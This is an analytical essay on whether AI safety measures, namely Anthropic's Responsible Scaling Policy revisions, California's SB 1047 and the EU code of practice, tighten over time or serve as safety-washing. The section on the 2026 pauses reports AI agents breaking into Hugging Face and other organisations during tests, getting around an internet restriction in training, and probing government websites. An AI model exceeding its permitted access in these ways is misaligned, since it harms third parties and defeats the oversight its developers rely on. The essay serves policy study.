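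Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new threshold for AI research. First, the company must delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither rule applies when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. A pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which it gave as its reason for changing the policy.

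Anthropic replaced the general promise with two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its public models and from any internal ones that are significantly more dangerous. Anthropic must acknowledge in them when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals against which the company grades its own progress. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has missed them.

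Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The July revision narrowed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also required the company to disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic also clarified that it would not treat the research threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors kept the overall pace the same.

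The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons, almost three months early. The target was to match the combined findings of everyone in its "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries, and Anthropic made the comparison itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company set a new goal the same month of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

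### Why GovAI's authors changed their minds

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analyzed version 3.0 for GovAI, at first viewed it rather negatively. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They did not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even one in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable while justifying a release.

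They were less worried about the loss because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because the escape clause had made all its commitments conditional in principle. As they described the change, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones, while under version 3.0 it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

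Their more positive view also rests on a comparison of three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more. They preferred the third option. They particularly valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explained in a structured way why it went ahead with its models, including internal ones. They also welcomed a new commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost was comparable.

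The comparison is less favourable to version 3.0 than it looks. Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic justify a release by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk, so the incentive to understate that addition remains. The improvement is that the company must now make the argument in writing and get it past the board and the Trust. The comparison also omits a fourth option, returning to the narrow escape clause of 2023 and promising to pause in all but an extreme emergency. Anthropic would have rejected this option for the same reason it rejected pausing alone, but a grader who doubts that reason should consider it too.

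Williams and Freund still had several concerns. Other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They also argued that if the underlying problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. They concluded that the revision's overall value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

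### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The timing suggests that the breaches led to the pause. The RSP probably did not require it, since version 3.0 removed earlier references to cyber operations and has no threshold for them.

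OpenAI's record is more mixed. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. That is close to how an if-then commitment should work. Its other pauses followed incidents. Axios reported on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. In September OpenAI announced a much wider pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got around a restriction on internet access during training, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably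 stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. The report does not establish whether the framework required this or OpenAI's managers decided it.

Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

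Anthropic delayed training because its safeguards were not good enough for the next model, which looks like what it promised in 2023. But the July version of its policy probably did not require the delay. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor is close. He described the decision as a new, higher standard the company had recently set for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called such measures steps "which we hope to formalize over time" and still rejected a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

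Some of the measures were costly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. On a trial basis, the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using that model to develop more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

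Outsiders can't easily check how much the training delay cost. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work on them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The newsletter Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining began. It also noted that Anthropic had released updated models on 9 November, so sales continued.

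The same newsletter supplied the best evidence that the delay was real. In its October prospectus, issued before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay. The delay may have slowed the company's progress by six weeks, or by much less if staff and computers had other useful work to do, and the prospectus doesn't show which.

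California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, but Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so the RSP has less legal backing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as proof that the company would write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were already falling short of a newer promise, made in September, to host independent evaluators with access like that of employees. By his account, both companies were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

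Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February, but delayer training in November anyway. This weakens the assumption, on which GovAI's analysis partly relied, that the company would never have paused on its own, although the six-week delay is far shorter than the open-ended wait the old policy could have required. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could also have compared Anthropic's security with a published list of measures and objected if training resumed too early. In January, Anthropic alone will decide whether it has done enough, as Tech Trenches complained.

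## The case that the compromises are ratchets

The people who devised company safety frameworks did not expect them to be enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called them a first step that concerned companies could take by themselves, and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risk. METR hoped that several companies would soon adopt such policies and learn which tests and safeguards worked. Regulators could then use the tested methods and hire the people who had applied them. METR also hoped that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and expected them to demand higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

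Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes three goals he had in 2023. A policy would pressure a company to build safeguards, because missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety would be embarrassing. It would also test practices that lawmakers could later require. And by tying tests to specific dangers, it would help companies and governments reach a shared understanding of the risks.

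The testbed is the part that most resembles a ratchet, because it was meant to give lawmakers the minimum standard Karnofsky hoped for. If political will was weak, company practice might be the best protection available.

### The argument in 2023

Karnofsky supported these policies even though he thought the risk called for more. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the hardware they need. But some people thought the risks were far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of them could support a pause that depended on test results. Someone who doubts that models will become dangerous gives up little by promising to stop if they do. Once people agreed that some evidence would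 justify a pause, they could revise the conditions later.

He also saw a risk that governments would mistake company policies for sufficient protection, but considered it fairly low. Lawmakers with strong public support would go further than the industry wanted, he argued, and without such support an industry standard with conditional pauses would be a major benefit. One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would survive the job losses from dismantling much of the chip industry.

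Anthropic's ambiguous test results later exposed a weakness in this plan, since people who agree on a condition may still disagree about whether a model has met it. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, expected some benefit even from early versions. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that a policy like Anthropic's made important safeguards more urgent and a pause more likely if the company could not build them in time. (His estimate that RSPs could cut risk perhaps tenfold applied only to very good ones, and he assumed international regulation as well.)

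Christiano did not consider RSPs a substitute for regulation, because he thought some companies would not adopt them, oversight would probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer. But he expected RSPs to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers information about existing practice, building the necessary experience, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He noted that he was not a policy expert. He also said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder, so his support depended partly on their working as a ratchet.

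Christiano praised the requirement in Anthropic's policy to define ASL-4 before going beyond ASL-3, but the company later dropped it. He also hoped for independent oversight of changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's new power over outside reviews is a step in that direction, but it covers Risk Reports, not the policy itself.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's account of how the policy worked inside Anthropic is mixed, which makes it more credible than a simple defence, although outsiders can check little of it. He judges the policy by his rule of seeking the most risk reduction per unit of business pain. He uses this rule because he worries that burdensome safeguards with modest benefits will take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, tempt others to follow their wording but ignore their purpose, and cause a backlash against safety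 in general.

Karnofsky's main example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Researchers at Anthropic worked on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. The company then had to build the classifiers into its products, keep them cheap to run, respond to customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partner companies to use them. Many of the employees involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks the policy gave them a common goal.

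He calls this a partial success. The classifiers mainly guard against helping novices make chemical and biological weapons, which he does not count among the most extreme risks from AI. He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. But Karnofsky worries that this focus took attention away from many smaller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protection against sophisticated colleagues who already had access to the weights. He thinks such protection was unrealistic in the time available.

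Preparation for ASL-4 failed. Employees generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that stage, and Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The goal was too distant to create urgency, so staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have been so disruptive. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

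Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. This seriously limits the ratchet, because the policy worked while the safeguards were manageable but stopped working when they might have required a long pause. He proposes choosing goals within reach and replacing them as the company meets them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security methods and set more detailed goals for them. Launching a project is much easier than completing one, so this is only weak evidence that the new approach works.

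Karnofsky also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the main goals of RSPs. But METR's 2023 post listed readiness to pause as a key part of a good policy, though it allowed for an escape clause. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2026 essay quoted an earlier text where he described commitments to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this meant only when other companies did the same. Critics who expected a pause therefore had some basis for it in what supporters wrote.

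Karnofsky sees some progress on regulation, since much of the most promising legislation requires companies to have something like an RSP. But he doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down. He now puts more hope in companies adopting safeguards that don't slow them down, which lawmakers could then require.

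This makes the ratchet depend more on companies. If lawmakers require only what companies already do, company practice limits the law as much as it supports it, and the law can't become stricter until companies improve. Anthropic has tried to address this by continuing to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry and planning to publish a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risks increase.

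The third goal, a shared understanding of the risks, was also only partly met. Anthropic acknowledges that its thresholds did little to create agreement about how dangerous its models were. Karnofsky points to a smaller benefit from Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Employees could still loosen a safeguard after the report came out, but those considering a change often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next report.

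### The defence of the amended California bill

Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 mainly by pointing to its immediate effects. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he said that innovation and safety were compatible and that he had not accepted every requested change. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, he described the bill as writing into law commitments that the largest companies had already made voluntarily.

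If companies were already keeping those commitments, such a law would change little for them. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024) argued that legal duties were still necessary because they would put competitors on an equal footing. He called the bill a "measured first step" and hoped further amendments could address industry's main concerns without abandoning its purpose. Wiener's office helped arrange the article, which appeared on the morning of 15 August, the day of the main amendments.

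A week earlier, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had called the stronger version of the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned against removing its basic measures. The August amendments then removed the Frontier Model Division and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. If the letter is taken literally, the final bill fell below the minimum.

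The final bill can be read more favourably, because it kept the safety testing, basic precautions and whistleblower protections that the four professors had emphasised. At least one of them, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, continued to defend it, arguing on 30 August that powerful technology companies were trying to kill the bill despite claiming to support AI safety (Lessig, 2024, *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, also gave the revised bill his "strong support" (Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*).

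Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, pointed to changes that made it clearer or stricter. The bill did not cover harm caused by publicly accessible information, but the amendments limited this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. The exception would not have applied to a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon. The state could also have published whistleblowers' reports, with sensitive details removed.

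The bill left some room to tighten its rules without another vote. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* described it as "adaptive", and the Government Operations Agency could have tightened the rules through its powers over the computing threshold and auditors. But restoring general penalties that apply before harm occurs, or lowering the threshold for fine-tuning, would have required new legislation, over the objections of the same opponents.

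### The defence of the EU code

Bengio was also one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

They also wanted the European Commission to review the code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and asked for a separate channel for whistleblowers. Not all their requests would have made the rules stricter. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and wanted the Commission to keep it focused on the most advanced models as more models passed the Act's computing threshold.

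Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, put more weight on the code's direct effects. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he argued that no company's framework fully covered all four of the code's mandatory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's omitted loss of control. The code would also require companies to explain how a model could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and decide in advance which levels of risk were unacceptable. Most companies had only compared test results with capability thresholds.

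Papadatos called the code a regulatory floor for later policies, but he saw gaps in it. The code did not cover models that companies used only internally, and it let companies decide how much risk was acceptable. He contrasted this with US aviation, where the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He also doubted that the fines would deter companies that already spent far more than they earned.

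Other supporters relied more on future revisions. Commenting on a draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the code largely collected what companies already did or had promised to do, so for now it would help them comply more than it would raise standards. The institute welcomed regular updates as a way to strengthen the code over time. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI called the final code a strong foundation but asked for more detail on outside evaluations and on how to identify systemic risks.

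The code can also become stricter without a formal revision. Signatories must keep their safety frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why they change them. If one company develops a better safeguard, the others may eventually have to match it. Whether that happens depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state-of-the-art" and on whether leading companies keep improving their safeguards.

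### What has to be true

The ratchet argument works only if the measure lasts, someone has the power and the will to tighten it, and there is enough time. SB 1047 failed the first condition when Newsom vetoed it. In a statement after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener claimed that the debate had forced AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer, and that the coalition's work would "continue to bear fruit". SB 53 partly supports this, but any such benefit came from the campaign, not the amended text.

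Company frameworks have lasted as documents, but some of their commitments have not. Karnofsky argues that companies cannot change their frameworks at will, citing the year between when he began pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and when the company adopted it. This shows that revision is slow, at least at Anthropic, but the pause commitment still disappeared. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards whatever competitors do is better evidence of a ratchet, though the company could revise that promise too.

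The EU code is in the strongest position, because a company that leaves it still has to comply with the AI Act. Papadatos mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the Act's duties for general-purpose models, but those duties still began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The Commission can revise the code, although a much stricter version might lose signatories.

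All three compromises need time to tighten, and several of their supporters expect to have little of it. Bengio and his co-signatories thought catastrophic risks could emerge within years. In 2023, Karnofsky saw more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within a few years, and thought sufficient protection would not be realistic in that case. If the Commission reviews the code every two years, the first review is due around July 2027 and the second around July 2029. Anthropic's leadership thought its models might cross the higher thresholds by early 2028, and only the first review would come before then. Someone who shares that forecast can count on at most one round of tightening, so the compromises have to be worth having mainly for what they do now.

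## The case that the compromises are safety-washing

Critics doubt that company safety frameworks are worth having even for what they do now. They usually charge that the frameworks are too weak for the danger, that companies won't keep them when doing so is costly, and that the people promoting them know this and let others believe otherwise. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a company can sincerely adopt a weak policy or break a promise it meant to keep.

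### Whether the frameworks could control the risk

In *Taking control*, published ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued that voluntary policies could not deal with a risk of human extinction. They wrote for Control AI, a campaign group that Miotti directs, and quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who had coined "clean coal".

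They objected that RSPs reverse the usual burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead. Under an RSP, they argued, development continues until a test shows that a model is already dangerous, which is too late if the danger is extinction. They also objected that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and whether a competitor's recklessness releases it from its promises. They added that nobody had developed safeguards for the most powerful systems, and that the tests could work only with a complete list of dangerous abilities, although users regularly discover new ones long after a model's release.

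Several of these objections have held up well. Anthropic later dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, and in 2026 it cited ambiguous test results as a reason for rewriting its policy. The objection about the burden of proof weakened in 2024, when Anthropic began to require a positive case that a model was far from a threshold. A fifth objection, that RSPs did not oblige a company to say how it would respond to a dangerous model, was wrong about Anthropic, whose 2023 policy described its response.

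Miotti and Wasil's alternative shows how much risk reduction they required. Governments would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which Miotti and Wasil described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could exceed this cap, once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to demonstrate safety first. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting AI development in an emergency, and regulators would practise using it.

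The proposed cap was a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the threshold for new models in SB 1047. It would have banned models outside MAGIC that those laws would only have regulated. Miotti and Wasil cited polling in which 82 percent of respondents preferred to slow down AI development, but wanting to slow down is a much vaguer position than supporting a cap this low.

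Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, made a more technical criticism in 2023. He thought RSPs overlapped with ordinary risk management but omitted its foundations. In the standard procedure, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes its plans until the estimates fall below the limit. Afterwards it monitors the risks and reports them to the people affected.

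RSPs set no numerical limit on risk. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if it did happen, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had misjudged the risk or been unlucky. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, requires reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to at most once in 10,000 years.

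Campos also argued that RSPs had no method for finding risks nobody had thought of. Nuclear accidents have often surprised engineers, and at Fukushima several things went wrong at once. An AI model's abilities might likewise be dangerous only in combination. He thought that tests of dangerous abilities were useful for monitoring risks already identified, but could not replace the search for new ones.

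Campos also attacked the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that less careful companies would do worse. Every leading company can find a reason to consider itself one of the careful ones, so all of them could use a clause meant for exceptional cases. Campos was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, but Anthropic broadened it a year later.

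The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to estimate. Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had the same problem and learned to make estimates through practice. He wanted an independent body to select forecasters and experts who would estimate, for example, how likely particular states were to steal an ASL-3 model. But such estimates are difficult to check. Forecasters and researchers he consulted informally put the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction above 1 percent, and some put it as high as 5 percent. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 and no catastrophe has followed, but that is weak evidence about whether the estimates were reasonable. The public would still have seen from the numbers how much risk a company was prepared to take.

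Campos's criticism applies much less to the EU code than to the early RSPs, because the code requires such estimates and limits, although companies choose the limits themselves.

Christiano told critics that having an RSP was better than having none, and that they should name concrete failures. Campos named several. He wanted companies to keep the policies but call them "voluntary safety commitments" and publish alongside them the rules that would be sufficient. Anthropic has since done something similar by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One reader of Campos's critique agreed that the RSPs of the time were insufficient, said this was never in dispute, and supported the policies because they would make better regulation easier to pass.

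### What a promise is worth if its author can rewrite it

The charge changed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compared the RSP to a website's privacy policy that promises never to share users' private messages but includes a clause allowing changes to the policy. If the site used that clause to share all the messages, its users would feel deceived, even though the clause had been there from the start.

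Habryka based his complaint on the document and on what Anthropic's employees had said. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". Some had also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

These are one person's recollections, but he also quoted a written exchange. Someone had complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage in which Anthropic committed to pausing, and called such criticism lazy.

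Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had only been describing the policy as it then stood, not saying whether Anthropic might change it. He added that he had always said the plan depended heavily on turning RSPs into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should put less weight on the plan. That fairly explains why RSPs once looked like a good bet, but it leaves open what Anthropic had promised in the meantime. Habryka pointed out that the original critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause. He and Hubinger had also set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, with no exception for a change in the policy. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

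Karnofsky's defence was that the escape clause had always been public. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to continue if others posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. However, the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

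Anthropic never made such an announcement, because it rewrote the policy before the clause came into play. Karnofsky thought waiting would have been worse, because if a company invoked the clause and nobody took notice, other developers would learn that they could drop their commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He also doubted that Anthropic could have shown convincingly that the danger was immediate. These are reasonable arguments for changing the policy early, but the early change meant that the public never got the warning METR had attached to the exception.

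Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that it was better to announce the change in advance but still considered the change a broken promise. He had read the old clause as a provision for emergencies, whereas under the new policy Anthropic could be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. He also sided with a commenter, aysja, who thought it misleading to present the change as the natural development of a living document, because people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove its promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had expected fundamental changes from the beginning, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

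He was right to ask for specifics, but the critics had some. Hubinger's comment was public, and GovAI's analysts also said the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, and directed his complaint at other employees. Robert Long, another participant in the debate, observed that part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "commitment". Anthropic followed its own procedure for revising the policy, but it also abandoned something that at least one of its senior employees had publicly defended as a commitment. That is enough to justify the critics' main complaint.

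Whether critics predicted this beforehand also matters, because anyone can claim to have seen it coming. In an October 2023 comment on an earlier post about RSPs, Joe Collman doubted that they would lead a company to pause. He wrote that without objective tests that everyone had accepted, a company could always argue that the danger was fairly high but that pausing alone would not help. Anthropic gave very similar reasoning more than two years later. Habryka says he had repeatedly predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before having to meet them. After the revision, a commenter who had taken a different view of RSPs conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine", while rejecting significant parts of his wider argument.

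Yudkowsky's claim to have called the policy empty is harder to assess. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* remembered him making such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024, with more than 30 people in the room. The commenter who had asked for evidence wanted it in writing, and distinguished an insufficient policy from an empty one. They wrote that a vegan diet is grossly insufficient to end animal suffering but not empty.

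The RSP was not empty in this sense, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards. But its record suggests that outsiders can rely on such a policy only while it doesn't demand too much of the company. Karnofsky partly agrees. He wrote that if a company adopts a commitment just to look good, it will probably have little or no effect, and the company will abandon it once it clearly constrains what the company does. He thinks RSPs depend on people inside the company who take them seriously, which would mean that outsiders have to judge those people as well as the policy.

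Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that his pessimism had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week training delay is closer to this than anything it had done before, but it is hardly an extended pause.

### Whether anyone meant to mislead

The most serious charge is that supporters of RSPs concealed what they believed. Leahy and Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, wrote in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that in a saner world all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) would already have stopped. They claimed that many people working on AI safety agreed but did not say so publicly. RSPs gave these people something milder to support, and gave politicians a way to claim that they had acted. Leahy and Alfour counted hiding one's beliefs as lying if it predictably misled others, whatever the intention.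 They also accused people of lying for personal gain.

Christiano, one of their main targets, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

Hubinger said he would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he did not think asking governments for a general pause was good policy. He argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had harmed it.

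Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed the claim about what people privately believed. He wrote that many of those accused thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10 percent, so they were not hiding a belief that a halt was necessary. He himself thought good RSPs could reduce the risk to less than 5 percent if a regulator required them. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation of bad faith. He thought such an accusation needed very strong evidence because it made further discussion almost impossible.

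Leahy and Alfour had a point about silence. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, thought that many of them said only things they believed but left out views that sounded too extreme. Hubinger's answer also shows that someone could favour a halt in principle and still promote RSPs as the practical policy. But he had praised campaigns for a pause in the opening sentence of his post on RSPs, which suggests he was not hiding his sympathy with them. Experts can leave the public with a poor idea of how worried they are by choosing which proposal to emphasise, but that does not show they are lying about the proposal.

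After the 2026 revision, critics again questioned Anthropic's intent. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had benefited so much from appearing bound that outsiders could not reasonably think it gave that impression by accident. Habryka said the policy had given employees "social license" to work there, and doubted that senior employees had been deceived, since they had helped draft it.

A motive to deceive does not prove intent, and error is also a plausible explanation. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Karnofsky noted that companies first adopted RSPs when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak. Habryka's own account also suggests error in at least one area. He described employees as vastly overconfident that Anthropic could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and overconfident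 people believe what they say. The company could then be at fault for making careless promises and not correcting the impression they left, which is serious, without having planned to deceive anyone.

### Whether the charge fits the laws

Most of this criticism concerned company policies. Critics mainly fault the two public measures for doing too little, as in Eleveld and Jaisimha's fear of complacent lawmakers and Newsom's warning of false security. They do not accuse the drafters of making promises they could later withdraw.

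Habryka contrasted such laws with if-then commitments. He counted SB 1047's liability provisions as direct regulation, because making developers pay for harm works somewhat like a tax on AI development. He thought the EU's AI Act was also closer to direct regulation, since it imposes duties on all developers of the most advanced models as soon as it takes effect, even if no test has shown a model to be dangerous.

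A law with penalties is harder to describe as safety-washing because a company can't rewrite it alone. Someone else decides whether the company has broken it, and even a developer who considers the rules pointless has a reason to comply. The EU code is also harder to describe this way because, although voluntary, it is backed by the AI Act. This defense would have been weaker for the amended SB 1047, which had narrower fines.

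A law with penalties may still change nothing, especially if it mostly requires what the largest companies have already promised. But those companies can't drop a legal requirement as easily as Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, which lasted less than two and a half years.

Habryka judges regulation mainly by how much it slows the growth of AI capabilities now and prepares governments to slow it further. By that standard, the amended bill and the EU code achieve little, because neither limits how quickly developers can build more capable models. A defender of RSPs replied that there was almost no political support for rules meant to slow AI immediately, and more for rules based on tests of dangerous abilities.

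## Graders who accept neither description

Neither "ratchet" nor "safety-washing" fits some graders' views well. Some think even the weakened measures are too burdensome, so they neither hope for stronger ones later nor complain that these are too weak. Others support weak measures but deny that they will be enough.

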